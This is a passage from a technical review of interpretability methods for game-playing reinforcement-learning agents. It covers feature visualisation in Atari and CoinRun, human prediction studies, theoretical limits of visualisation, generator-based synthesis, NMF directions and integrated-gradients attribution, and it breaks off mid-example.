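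| Seaquest | output | DQN, Rainbow | 1 | varies with the algorithm | none |

The images from the third layer cover 16 of 256 neurons, or about 6 per cent, excluding the submarine neuron. The researchers took the first few neurons in each layer's numbering. That order is arbitrary, so these neurons were not chosen for how good their images looked. The researchers noticed the submarine neuron, by contrast, because its behaviour was easy to recognise.

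The published images may still be selective in other ways. Petroski Such and colleagues took them from runs they call representative, but state no rule for choosing them. They also used only a handful of the 55 games, and their purpose was to demonstrate the software's potential.

For the third-layer images in Seaquest, the researchers adjusted the regularisation by hand to improve image quality. Suppose a weak smoothness penalty produces speckle, a strong one produces a blur, and one in between produces something like a fish. Someone who then picks the fish-like image has used their knowledge of the game to choose it. The image still contains information about the network, because the penalty cannot create fins on its own, but its resemblance to a fish is no longer independent evidence that the neuron detects fish.

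Blind rating would have reduced this problem. A rater who did not know the game could describe each image, or match images to games, and the researchers could count the successes. Images from untrained networks would show how often people see objects that training did not put there. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's output, have raised a similar concern. Rupprecht and colleagues mention research in which such maps looked believable even for networks with random weights. The Atari collection includes a copy of each newly trained agent from before its training, so trained and untrained networks could be compared for algorithms like Ape-X, though not for the Dopamine agents. The researchers describe their results as initial and call for a more systematic study.

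### Clouds of colour in CoinRun

The CoinRun study compared its agent with GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. For each network, it synthesised inputs for the first three channels of the first layer and of an intermediate layer. The agent's intermediate layer was 2b, the third of its five convolutional layers. Each search maximised a single neuron at the centre of its map, with jitter of up to 2 pixels for the first layers and 8 for the intermediate ones.

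In the first layer, the two networks produced images of similar quality. At the intermediate depth, the classifier's images contained detailed patterns, while the CoinRun agent's contained only featureless clouds of colour. The first-layer result shows that the code worked on the CoinRun agent, at least where the search is easy.

The researchers then varied the method and the agent's training:

| Change | Purpose |
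|---|---|
| More jitter, and less jitter | to find patterns that survive shifts of a different size |
| A penalty on the squared activations of the first layer | to discourage the extreme colours that filled the middle of the images |
| The "caricature" objective, which maximises the dot product between the image's activations and those of a chosen reference image | to exaggerate a whole pattern of activity instead of exciting one neuron |
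| Weighted combinations of channels, found by non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | to allow for features that no single channel represents |
| Retraining with randomly generated sprites, the small pictures that represent objects in the game | to expose the agent to more varied shapes |
| Retraining with noise added to the images, either independent for each pixel or correlated between neighbours | to make the agent less dependent on exact pixel values |
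| A brief trial of adversarial training, in which the training images include small changes designed to mislead the network | to remove responses to patterns that people would ignore |

None of these changes noticeably improved the images. The penalty on first-layer activations shrank the region of extreme colour, but what was left was no easier to read. The researchers did not rotate or rescale the images during the search, because CoinRun's frames have a fixed orientation and scale. They did not explore adversarial training much, so its failure is weaker evidence than the others.

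Some of the failures help to narrow down the cause. The NMF combinations did not give clearer images, which suggests that the problem was not single neurons mixing several features. The caricature objective did not help either, although it is often one of the easiest kinds of visualisation to get working, which suggests that the problem was not a poor choice of target. Layer 2b does have interpretable features, because the same researchers used real game frames to find channels there that respond to coins, buzzsaws and the ends of platforms. A cloud of colour is therefore not evidence that a neuron lacks a recognisable role in the game.

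### The visual-shortcut explanation

The researchers suspect that CoinRun requires little visual ability. The game draws its objects from a small stock of pictures, so an agent can tell them apart by small patterns of pixels. This shortcut works on the narrow range of images the game produces. But the search that synthesises inputs can reach any possible image, and the shortcut's behaviour is unpredictable outside the game's range.

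A made-up coin detector shows how this could lead to a cloud. Let a neuron look at the red, green and blue values of a pixel, each between 0 and 1, and compute

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{red} + \text{green} - \text{blue} - 1.2)$$

| Pixel | Red, green, blue | *h* |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Sky | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0 |
| Grey wall | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| White trail | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
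| Pure yellow | 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 |

If these are the only colours in the game, the neuron fires for every coin and for nothing else. But pure yellow activates it most, more than twice as strongly as a coin does. If the search maximises this response at many positions, it will produce a yellow area with no disc, rim or shine, because the neuron can detect coins without these features. A person who saw the result would have trouble guessing that the neuron detects coins.

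The same arithmetic may account for the extreme colours. A weighted sum of red, green and blue reaches its maximum when each value is at one end of its range. This leaves eight combinations: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. These are the colours that the researchers called extremal and tried to suppress. A neuron in layer 2b behaves like a weighted sum of pixels only across inputs that keep the same units active, but this would still push the search towards those eight colours. The researchers left the origin of the colours as an open question.

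One of the agent's mistakes is consistent with it using shortcuts. When a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall, the value function rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single time step, as though the agent had seen a coin. A detector that relied on the full appearance of a coin would be less likely to make this error.

The explanation also covers the failure of the retraining experiments, but less well, because new sprites and added noise should make some shortcuts useless. The researchers reply that an agent could still solve the altered game with simple shortcuts of another kind. That may be right, but it makes the explanation hard to refute unless someone identifies the shortcuts. The researchers did not isolate the pixel configurations that a given neuron uses, or show that pasting such a configuration into a frame activates the neuron. They connect the problem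 with their broader hypothesis that interpretable features depend on varied training. They also note that the gradient has to pass through the earlier layers, so erratic responses there could spoil the images for layer 2b even if its neurons have clear roles.

### Why the results differ

Depth probably does not explain the difference between the Atari and CoinRun images. Both sets of neurons are in the third convolutional layer and respond to an area about two fifths of the screen's width. The CoinRun network's design should even have made synthesis easier. It uses a form of pooling that gives more continuous gradients, with a window and stride chosen to avoid grid patterns, whereas the Atari network relies on large strides.

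The choice of penalties could matter. Petroski Such and colleagues found that total variation and L1 penalties helped with some images, and the CoinRun researchers describe neither as a remedy. But total variation probably would not have improved the CoinRun images, because a featureless cloud is already smooth. Rupprecht and colleagues also tried it on an Atari agent without success.

Colour is a more interesting explanation. The Atari agents receive greyscale frames, so a search that pushes pixels to their extremes produces light shapes on a dark background, or the reverse. Many Atari objects look like this, such as the ball in Pong, which is a small bright rectangle. In CoinRun, the same kind of search produces patches of magenta and cyan, which resemble nothing in the game. Both sets of neurons could rely on equally crude shortcuts, and still only the Atari ones would produce images that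 remind people of objects.

The robot-arm agents of Dai and colleagues help test this idea because they also received 64×64 colour images and learned with PPO. Their networks have only two convolutional layers, and the search ran for just 20 steps. In the second layer, the synthesised inputs of agents trained with domain randomisation resembled the red target, surrounded by the complementary blue-green. Agents trained without it on the Fetch, one of the two arms, had many mostly red images.

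So colour input and PPO do not always lead to unreadable images. The target in these experiments was a plain red ball, though, and a patch of red looks much more like a red ball than like a coin or a buzzsaw. Whether people can read a synthesised input may depend as much on how simple the game's objects are as on what the network has learned.

Dai and colleagues also tested this interpretation by placing a red cube in the scene as a distractor. The Fetch agents trained without randomisation normally reached the ball every time. With the cube present, their success rate fell to 78 per cent, and to 24 per cent for those that also received their joint positions. A yellow or blue ball had much less effect. The agents seem to have located the target largely by its redness, as the images suggested. This is evidence about whole agents, not about particular second-layer filters.

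Their results for output neurons were less encouraging, because the images for the value function and the actions were mostly uninterpretable despite some large-scale structure. Red also dominated these images for Fetch agents without randomisation. Others had similar difficulty with DQN's outputs, so the single Rainbow neuron remains the exception.

The researchers also judged their images by different standards, so an image that one group counted as a promising hint might have counted as a failure for another. Petroski Such and colleagues looked for fragments that resembled something in the game and said when they were unsure. The CoinRun researchers compared their images with those from an ImageNet classifier, while Rupprecht and colleagues wanted images that resembled valid game states. The CoinRun researchers also took the earlier Atari work as evidence that the method struggles on Atari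 too.

A fair comparison would apply the same code and penalties to both kinds of agent and ask the same raters to judge the images without knowing their source. No such comparison appears to have been published, and neither study seems to have been repeated on a convolutional game-playing agent since 2020. The nearest later work, *Using Part-based Representations for Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes an agent that balances a pole and receives a few numbers about its state instead of pixels. Each number has a name, so nobody had to interpret a picture. The researchers started each number at 0.5 and searched for the values that made a given action most probable. The pole's angle moved to the side that matched the action, while the other numbers hardly changed.

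Research on convolutional agents has used other methods. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a box-pushing agent by intervening on its activations and by using probes, which are small models that predict a chosen concept from those activations. Synthesis is still used for image models. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), researchers optimised images to match activation directions that stood for concepts such as "boat" and "cat". The images contained exaggerated features of the right objects, but the researchers still warned that synthetic images can be hard to interpret.

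## Whether synthesised inputs show what a neuron does in use

Synthesis searches all possible images for one that excites a neuron, but an agent's neurons normally process only game frames. The resulting image explains a neuron only if it helps someone predict how the neuron responds to the inputs it normally receives. Researchers have tested this mainly on image classifiers, mostly GoogLeNet (Inception V1), the network used as a comparison for the CoinRun agent.

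### Predicting a channel's response

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how well people can make such predictions. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs from a set of 50,000, one from those that activate a certain channel most and one from those that activate it least, and had to pick the strongly activating one. Reference images for the same channel appeared on either side of the screen, usually nine that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly. In some trials the references were photographs, and in others they were synthesised with the Lucid library, which Petroski Such and colleagues also applied to Atari agents.

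The first experiment had 10 participants who knew convolutional networks and covered 45 channels from nine blocks of layers. The second had 23 participants, 13 of them without such knowledge, and covered 80 channels from five of the blocks. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with a margin of two standard errors.

| Experiment | Reference images | Synthesised | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
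| First | nine strongest and nine weakest | 82 ± 4 | 92 ± 2 |
| Second | nine strongest and nine weakest | 72 ± 4 | 91 ± 3 |
| Second | one strongest | 64 ± 5 | 73 ± 4 |

Without references, participants in the first experiment did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Synthesised references clearly helped, but photographs helped more. With photographs, participants also reached correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster and were more often confident in them. Experts and lay people did about equally well.

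Guessing alone would score 50 per cent, so a score of 82 per cent overstates how often participants knew the answer. If they know it in a share *k* of trials and guess in the rest, the share of correct answers is *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, which gives *k* = 2*p* − 1. On this simple model, participants in the first experiment knew the answer in 64 per cent of trials with the synthesised references and 84 per cent with the photographs. With a single synthesised image, the figure was only 28 per cent.

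That last figure is the most relevant to the Atari work, which presents one synthesised input per neuron and none that activates it weakly. Even this figure comes from an easy version of the task. Borowski and colleagues wanted to find the best performance the images allow, so they drew the two photographs from opposite ends of the activation range. Choosing between two photographs that produce middling activations would probably be harder.

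With both kinds of reference image, accuracy was fairly high in most layers, and only the lowest and highest blocks seemed slightly harder. Photographs were more useful than synthesised images in most layers, but not for every channel. For one channel, four of ten participants chose correctly from synthesised images and nine of ten from photographs, while another channel had the reverse result. Ten answers per channel are too few to say much about either channel, but they suggest that the two kinds of image can complement each other.

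The experiment is also relevant to the worry that researchers publish only their most attractive images. Nine of the 45 channels had been chosen because they looked interpretable, and participants did only slightly better on these than on the randomly chosen ones. The difference was significant only when both kinds of reference were tested together.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural inputs. This reply is more convincing if the aim is to predict a neuron's activation than if it is to find out what causes it. In the earlier example of a neuron that fires for a bird on a branch, the neuron may be responding to the bird. If birds and branches appear together in both the reference and test photographs, a participant can still answer every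 question correctly by looking for branches.

Synthesised images should give people a better causal understanding of a unit, because they can in principle separate what activates it, such as a bird, from what often appears alongside, such as a branch. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, cite a 2021 follow-up that looked for this advantage over simpler alternatives and found no evidence of it.

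The prediction task would be easy to set up for an Atari agent, with 36×36 pieces of game frames in place of photographs. However, much of a Seaquest frame is plain water, so the weakly activating piece would often be empty, and people could do well by always choosing the piece with something in it. A control without reference images would expose this. Pairs in which both pieces contain an object, such as a submarine in one and a fish in the other, would be better still.

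### Activations beyond the normal range

The synthesised images in this experiment nearly always activated their channels about ten times as strongly as the chosen photographs did, although those photographs produced some of the strongest activations in the set. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the search once the activation matched that of the photographs, but the resulting images had much less colour contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

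The recognisable shapes appeared only once the search had pushed the channel's activation far above the level it reaches on photographs, which is a problem for the method. The shapes may still be exaggerated versions of what the channel normally responds to, which would explain why they helped the participants. But at that level a neuron can respond to something else altogether, as the made-up coin detector did when it responded more strongly to pure yellow than to any coin.

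For agents, researchers could report beside each image the activation it produces and the neuron's highest activation in recorded play. If the first were much higher, readers would know that the image shows the neuron in a state it never enters during a game.

### Comparing the paths through a network

If a synthesised image shows what makes a classifier recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units leading to the "cat" output as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on output neurons of Inception V1, because each output has a known class. They synthesised 10 images for each of 10 randomly chosen classes, then compared the activations that different images produce in each layer.

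Their measure of similarity was Spearman's rank correlation, which is high when two images put the units of a layer in nearly the same order, from least to most active. For each layer they computed it for pairs of photographs from the same class (*r*same), for photographs from different classes (*r*diff), and for photographs paired with synthesised images of the same class (*r*syn). They then placed the third value on a scale set by the other two:

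$$s = \frac{r_{\text{syn}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

The value of *s* is 1 if the network processes a synthesised cat as it would another photograph of a cat, and 0 if it processes the synthesised cat no more like a real cat than it would an aeroplane. For example, if the correlation were 0.50 between two cats, 0.30 between a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.32 between a real and a synthesised cat, *s* would be 0.02/0.20 = 0.1.

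*s* stayed roughly at zero through the first two thirds of the network, then rose in the last third, closer to the neuron that the images were made to excite. Two other measures of similarity gave similar results. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

The early layers provide weaker evidence than the middle layers. The comparison covers every filter at every position (802,816 values in the largest layer), so an image with the right parts in unusual places would score low even if the same filters responded to them. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation may differ from photographs in its simplest features. But they expect agreement in the middle layers, where earlier research had described units that respond to parts of objects, so the low scores there are harder to dismiss.

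The check used output neurons, many layers away from the pixels. A third-layer neuron in the Atari network has only two convolutional layers beneath it, so there is less room for separate paths, though two layers still allow some. An agent also has no classes, but one could replace "photographs of cats" with frames that strongly activate the neuron, and "photographs of aeroplanes" with frames that do not. However, Seaquest's scenery is nearly the same in every frame, so *r*same and *r*diff would both be high and close together, and small errors in either would change *s* a great deal. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers in which the two differed by less than 0.01. Comparing only the units inside the neuron's receptive field would reduce this problem.

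A method that passes the check could still mislead in other ways. Photographs that strongly activate a neuron, for example, pass just because they are photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to come up with ideas about a neuron and other methods to confirm them.

### What the best and worst inputs leave open

Geirhos and colleagues studied mathematically whether a better search could remove these doubts. They call a visualisation method unreliable if two units can have the same visualisation but behave differently on relevant inputs. Someone can deliberately build a network whose visualisations mislead in this way, but the theorems concern the more common case in which nobody has tampered with the network.

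The theorems treat a neuron as a function *f* that takes an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. An observer receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values, *f*max and *f*min. This favours the observer, since a real search may not find the true extremes. The observer may use any rule to predict the activation for a new image.

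One rule requires no insight. The observer can always guess the midpoint between *f*max and *f*min, and the guess will never be wrong by more than half the range:

$$|f(x) - \text{guess}| \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

The first theorem shows that, for neural networks in general, no rule can guarantee an error smaller than half the neuron's activation range. For any rule and any neuron, there is another neuron with the same best and worst inputs, and the same activations on them, for which the rule is wrong by at least that much on some image.

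A single pixel is enough to show why. Let *x* be its brightness, and take two neurons that a ReLU network can compute exactly:

$$f_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2x)$$

| Brightness | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| *f*₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two neurons can both give 0 for black and 1 for white, while on mid-grey the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. If an observer knows only the responses to black and white, any rule must make the same guess for both neurons on mid-grey, and that guess is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. By the second theorem, the observer also cannot reliably tell whether an activation is nearer to the maximum or the minimum.

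Knowing more about the neuron helps little. The same limit holds if the observer knows that the function is piecewise affine (made of flat pieces joined at creases, like a ReLU network's function) or that it never falls as pixels get brighter. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, no rule can guarantee an error below a quarter of the range. Knowing how fast the activation can change helps only if that rate is tightly limited. Full recovery is guaranteed only for constant functions and straight-line functions of one input.

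The negative result also covers weighted sums with more than one input. This is consistent with the algebra of first-layer filters, which compared inputs of equal length. Here each pixel ranges from 0 to 1, and the best patch reveals only the signs of the weights. For example, suppose one filter has weights 0.9 and −0.1 and a bias of 0.1, and another has weights 0.1 and −0.9 and a bias of 0.9. Both give 1 for a white pixel beside a black one and 0 for the reverse, but on two white pixels the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1.

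These are worst-case results, and Borowski's participants predicted better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because the way people read images may happen to suit the neurons that ordinary training produces. They consider it an open problem whether training tends to produce neurons that people would misread, though their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn.

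The theorems also count errors on every possible image, including noise that would never appear in a game. An explanation of an agent's neuron only has to work on game frames, which is a weaker requirement. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the argument also applies to the few natural images that activate a neuron most, because these too show only the top of its range. The argument therefore doesn't favour real frames over synthesised ones. In the one-pixel example, a single measurement on mid-grey would distinguish the two neurons. The equivalent for an agent would be to look at frames that activate the neuron moderately as well as those that activate it most.

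The theory suggests that neurons closer to a plain weighted sum should be easier to interpret, and Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception V1. They started the search from photographs that activate a unit strongly and measured how much the gradient turned from one step to the next. In a ReLU network, the gradient stays the same as long as the same units remain active. The gradient tended to turn less at the start of the search for units whose responses people had predicted better in earlier experiments (rank correlation −0.36). The relationship weakened when the researchers counted all 512 steps, and another measure of straightness showed no relationship. They treat the finding as preliminary.

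### Searching only among realistic images

One proposed remedy is to keep the search away from images that a network would never receive. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) did this with a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained the generator to reconstruct photographs from the activations of a late layer in a classifier. Its training rewarded images that resembled the original photograph, produced similar activations, and were classified as real by a second network trained to tell generated images from real photographs.

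The search then adjusts the code *y* instead of the pixels. If *G*(*y*) is the image that the generator makes from the code and *a* is the neuron's activation, the search looks for

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y}\,\bigl(a(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert\bigr)$$

The gradient passes from the neuron back to the pixels, as before, and then through the generator to the code. The researchers put a small penalty (λ = 0.005) on the length of the code and kept each number in it within a range typical of real photographs. The search can return only images that the generator can produce, even if other images might activate the neuron more strongly.

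The synthesised images looked far more like photographs than earlier ones. For hidden neurons in a network that classifies scenes, they mostly suggested the features that people had named after looking at real photographs. The images for one neuron, which people had labelled as responding to television screens, also included people on television.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether such images reflect the neuron or the generator used to make them. They trained three classifiers on ordinary photographs and distorted ones, with the distorted photographs in separate classes. For one classifier they cut each photograph into quarters and shuffled the pieces, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. Using the same generator for all three, they found that output neurons trained on ordinary photographs gave ordinary-looking images, while those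 trained on distorted photographs gave images with shuffled parts, swapped colours or washed-out detail.

This is good evidence that the generator lets the neuron influence the image. But the distortions affected whole images and the researchers judged the results by eye, so the test does not establish that the neuron caused every object in a synthesised image. The generator also gave poorer images for networks with a different design, including GoogLeNet. The researchers found no correlation between how strongly an image activates a neuron and how recognisable it is when they were choosing the settings that gave the best images. A clear image therefore does not show that the search has come close to the input that activates the neuron most strongly.

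### Generators for games

A generator trained on photographs would be of little use for Seaquest. Petroski Such and colleagues suggested training one on Atari frames, and Rupprecht and colleagues did so for 50 games. They recorded 10,000 frames of an agent's play and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each frame into a short code and reconstructs the frame from it. A standard autoencoder tends to lose small objects such as the ball in Pong, because a few wrong pixels hardly affect its overall error. The researchers therefore gave more weight to pixels that strongly affect the agent's output, and added a penalty for reconstructions that change this output.

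Agents played using only reconstructed frames, as a test of how much information the reconstructions kept. In Pong, the agent scored 14 on both the original and the reconstructed frames, compared with −8 on frames reconstructed by a standard autoencoder. In Q*bert, the score fell from 64 to 31, so this generator left out something the agent needed.

All of Rupprecht and colleagues' searches targeted the agent's outputs. They looked for frames in which every action has a high value, even the best action has a low value, the best and worst actions are far apart in value, or one chosen action has a high value. The results are evidence about whole agents and do not show what any neuron in a later convolutional layer detects. The same procedure could target a hidden neuron, but the generator is trained to preserve only details that affect the output. A detail that excites one third-layer neuron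 but barely changes the output could therefore be missing from every image.

In Seaquest, such images led to a testable claim. When the researchers maximised the value of each action in turn, many of the images showed very little oxygen. That makes sense for moving up, which takes the submarine to the surface, but it was also true of the other actions. They suspected that the agent had not learned to resurface, and when they watched it play, it died mostly of suffocation. They used the same method on an agent trained in a driving simulator where pedestrians always crossed carefully. The images of low-value situations contained traffic lights and other cars but no imminent collisions with people. When the researchers put the agent among distracted pedestrians, it ran them over.

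Chiswick, Braun and colleagues later extended the idea from single frames to sequences in *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, a set of undated slides that cite work from 2021. They point out that an agent may rely on memory, or on traces that its earlier actions have left in the game. An unrealistic frame would destroy those traces, and gradients cannot pass through an ordinary game program to restore them. They therefore trained a generator to imitate the agent and its environment together, and searched for sequences with high or low value, rising or falling value, or a particular series of actions. They also maximised and minimised one neuron in the agent's hidden state. This is closer to the question of what single neurons do, but the neuron was in the agent's memory, not in a convolutional layer, and they don't interpret it in the slides.

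### What the generator adds to the picture

One of the main reasons to synthesise images is to separate what a neuron responds to from what usually appears alongside it. A trained generator makes this harder. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, synthesising the input that most activates a lawn-mower neuron also produces grass, which suggests that the neuron responds to grass as well. But a generator trained on many images of lawn mowers on grass may draw the grass whether or not the neuron responds to it.

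The blinking features in Seaquest show how a generator could mislead a viewer. A third-layer neuron might respond to anything that blinks. For such a neuron, a search over pixels might produce blinking blobs of no particular shape. A generator trained on recorded play would more likely produce a blinking submarine with an almost empty oxygen meter, because that is where blinking occurs in the game. The second picture is much easier to read, but a viewer would probably call the neuron a detector of low oxygen, even though the submarine and the meter came from the generator.

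Two neurons that respond alike to every image the generator can produce will yield the same pictures, even if they respond differently to other images. A narrower generator makes the pictures easier to recognise, but they then fit more explanations of what the neuron responds to. If the generator can reproduce only its training frames, the search picks the recorded frame with the highest activation. With no generator to restrict the pixels, the search can end in the clouds of colour seen in CoinRun.

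The comparison with an untrained copy of the agent would help here too. If the same search on the untrained neurons also produced submarines, a submarine in the picture would be little evidence about the trained neuron. Researchers could also run each search with and without the generator. Features that appear both ways are more likely to come from the neuron, while an object that appears only with the generator needs separate evidence that the neuron responds to it.

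## What real game frames show about later-layer neurons

In a frame from recorded play, the game drew the submarine and the agent received it, so it cannot be something an image generator added. But a frame contains many things, and a high activation does not show which of them the neuron responded to.

### Activation movies and maximally activating patches

The simplest method is to watch the network while it plays. Petroski Such and colleagues published software that makes a movie with the game screen on the left and the activations of every layer on the right, from the input frames to the outputs. Each third-layer channel appears as a 7×7 grid of squares, and brighter squares mean higher activation. The viewer looks for a channel whose bright spot moves with something on the screen.

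A movie is a good way to notice such a channel, but it gives no measure of how reliably the channel follows the object. The same software therefore includes a tool that finds maximally activating patches, the pieces of real frames that drive a filter highest:

1. Let the agent play, and save the observations it receives.
2. Run each observation through the network and store the chosen filter's map of activations.
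3. Find the highest activation in each map, and note its row and column.
4. Sort the maps by their highest activation.
5. For the maps at the top of the list, work out which part of the screen could have influenced the peak, and display it.

The last step uses the receptive field to trace the peak back to the screen. If the third layer's positions are numbered from 0 to 6, position *i* covers pixels 8*i* to 8*i* + 35. A peak in row 2 and column 5 therefore corresponds to pixel rows 16 to 51 and pixel columns 40 to 75 in all four input frames. An object anywhere in this box, even in one corner, could have caused the peak.

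The tool keeps only one peak per map. If a filter responds to fish and a frame contains three, the tool shows only the patch around the strongest response.

### The submarine neuron

Petroski Such and colleagues found the submarine neuron in a movie of an Ape-X agent playing Seaquest. The brightest neuron in the third convolutional layer followed the submarine. Uber says that several neurons in this layer seemed to do this, and that the researchers then focused on one. They ran the patch finder on it and published the six observations that activated it most. The marked patch contained the submarine each time, and the neuron's synthesised input also resembled submarines. Uber concludes that the network had learned to recognise its own "virtual body".

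The six patches are weaker evidence than they look because each patch is large. When the submarine is in the middle of the screen, 25 of the 49 possible patches contain its centre. If a neuron did not respond to submarines and peaked at random positions, all six patches would then contain the submarine's centre about 2 per cent of the time, which is about one channel in a layer of 64. The six frames may also come from nearby moments in one game, and so not be independent tests. A match is much stronger evidence when the submarine is near a corner, where as few as one of the 49 patches contains its centre.

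The movie is better evidence, because a bright spot would not stay on a moving object for long by chance. But it doesn't show whether the neuron recognises the player's submarine specifically or responds to any submarine-like shape, including the game's enemy submarines.

A stricter test would compare the submarine's position with the neuron's peak at every step and report how often they agree. The collection contains the data for this test, with 2,500 steps of play for each agent and the hidden activations and console memory at each step. That memory is only 1,024 bits long but holds the complete state of the game, including the submarine's position. Petroski Such and colleagues instead used it to map the situations that different agents reach.

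In a later study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) had more control over what was on the screen. They examined an agent with 15 convolutional layers that had learned to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. When they moved only the cheese in a fixed maze, the activity in one channel moved with it. Nothing else in the picture had changed, so the cheese's position must have caused the difference. By visual inspection, they found that 11 of the 128 channels at this depth tracked the cheese, and they then tested these channels by replacing their activations. So a single channel that clearly tracks one object, like the submarine neuron, may be one of several that carry the same information.

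Petroski Such and colleagues found no comparable submarine neuron in the agents trained by ES or the GA, whose activity looked more distributed across neurons. They judged this by eye too, and the agents' behaviour may have affected the result. The evolved agents dived to the bottom and stayed there, so their submarines visited less of the screen. This would have made a channel that tracked the submarine harder to notice. The A2C agents played in the same way but learned from gradients, so comparing them with the evolved agents would help separate the effect of the training method from that of behaviour.

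### NMF directions in CoinRun's layer 2b

After synthesis produced only clouds of colour, the CoinRun researchers also sampled a few thousand real frames, well spaced in time, and recorded the activations in layer 2b. Rather than inspect the 32 channels one by one, they used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to find a smaller set of channel combinations that could approximately rebuild all the recorded activity.

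The method starts from a large matrix *A*. Each row stands for one position in one frame, and each column for one channel. Layer 2b has 32 × 32 positions, so 2,000 frames would give about two million rows and 32 columns. NMF approximates this matrix as a product of two smaller ones:

$$A \approx W H, \qquad W \ge 0, \; H \ge 0$$

Each row of *H* is a direction, a list of weights for the 32 channels. Each row of *W* gives the amount of every direction present at one position in one frame. For example, if there are three channels and the two directions are (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0), a position with activations (2, 3, 1) contains 2 units of the first direction and 3 of the second. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, and neither are the entries of *H* and *W*, so directions cannot cancel one another.

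NMF groups channels only by how they are active together. It does not use the layout of the screen, so shuffling the rows of the matrix would not change the directions.

For each of 16 directions, the researchers displayed the patches with the strongest activation, limiting the number from any one position so that the examples would vary. They then wrote labels by hand:

| Type of object | Labels |
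|---|---|
| Platforms and steps | left end of platform (two directions), right end of platform (two), step |
| Walls and boxes | short left-facing wall, long left-facing wall, left edge of box, top left corner of box |
| Things that matter for reward | coin, buzzsaw obstacle, agent or enemy moving right |
| Screen edges | top or right edge of screen |
| Mixed | buzzsaw obstacle or platform; velocity information or left edge of screen; left end of platform or bottom/right of screen (with a question mark) |

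Although this layer's synthesised inputs were unreadable, most of the labels for its directions name parts of the scenery that a player has to land on or jump over. Several directions share a label, and the patches do not show whether they are duplicates or differ in a way the labels don't capture.

The NMF directions were also nearly one-hot, with most of the weight on one channel and almost none on the others. NMF was therefore mainly picking out the most relevant individual channels. This supports labeling single channels in layer 2b, at least in this agent.

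*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), which applies NMF to a network that learned chess by playing against itself, gives a less encouraging picture of deeper networks. The matrix had 640,000 rows, one for each of the 64 squares in 10,000 positions, and 256 columns, one for each channel. The researchers extracted 36 directions from each of 20 blocks of layers. One direction in an early block marked the squares that pieces could reach by short diagonal moves, and another counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. But most directions in the later blocks remained unexplained. The number of directions may have been wrong, or activity at a square may no longer have represented information about that square. The researchers consider an interpretation definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input.

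### Fixing each screen position in turn

A list of the patches that activate a direction most strongly can hide that the direction responds to different things in different parts of the screen. In CoinRun, the agent is always in the centre, and the squares that encode its speed are always in the top left corner. A direction could respond to coins in one place and to something unrelated in another. If coins produced higher activations, patches with coins would fill the list.

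The CoinRun researchers therefore made a second kind of display. For each position in the layer, they looked for the frame with the strongest activation there, limiting how often they reused a frame. They then arranged the corresponding pieces of those frames in the layout of the screen, and made a piece transparent if even its strongest activation was weak.

For the coin direction, the left half of the display was mostly transparent because coins never appear in the left half of the agent's view. The transparent areas show only that nothing in the recorded frames activated the direction there, not how it would respond to a coin in those positions. The display also showed a response to the speed squares in the top left corner, which was not visible in the list of coin patches.

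### Attribution from a hidden layer to the value function

Patches show what activates a neuron, but the rest of the network may not use that neuron's output. Attribution addresses this by dividing a network output among the activations that produced it. The CoinRun researchers applied attribution to the value function.

They split the network at layer 2b. Let *A*(*x*) be the layer's activations for a frame *x*, and let *F* be everything that comes after, so that the value is *V*(*x*) = *F*(*A*(*x*)). One could multiply each activation by the gradient of *F*, which gives the effect of a small change. But the effect of an activation can level off as it grows, and the gradient at the end point would then miss what it had contributed earlier. The method of integrated gradients instead raises all the activations together from zero to their actual levels and averages the gradient along the way:

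$$\text{attribution}(x) = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\bigl(\alpha A(x)\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

The symbol ⊙ means that each activation is multiplied by its own average gradient. The researchers approximated the integral with ten values of α, from 0.1 to 1.

Take a network with only two activations in the layer, *c* for a coin and *e* for an enemy, and let

$$F(c, e) = 0.6 + 0.2\,\min(c, 1) - 0.1\,e$$

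A frame produces *c* = 2 and *e* = 1, so the value is 0.7. With both activations at zero it would be 0.6.

| | Coin | Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient at the actual activations | 0 | −0.1 |
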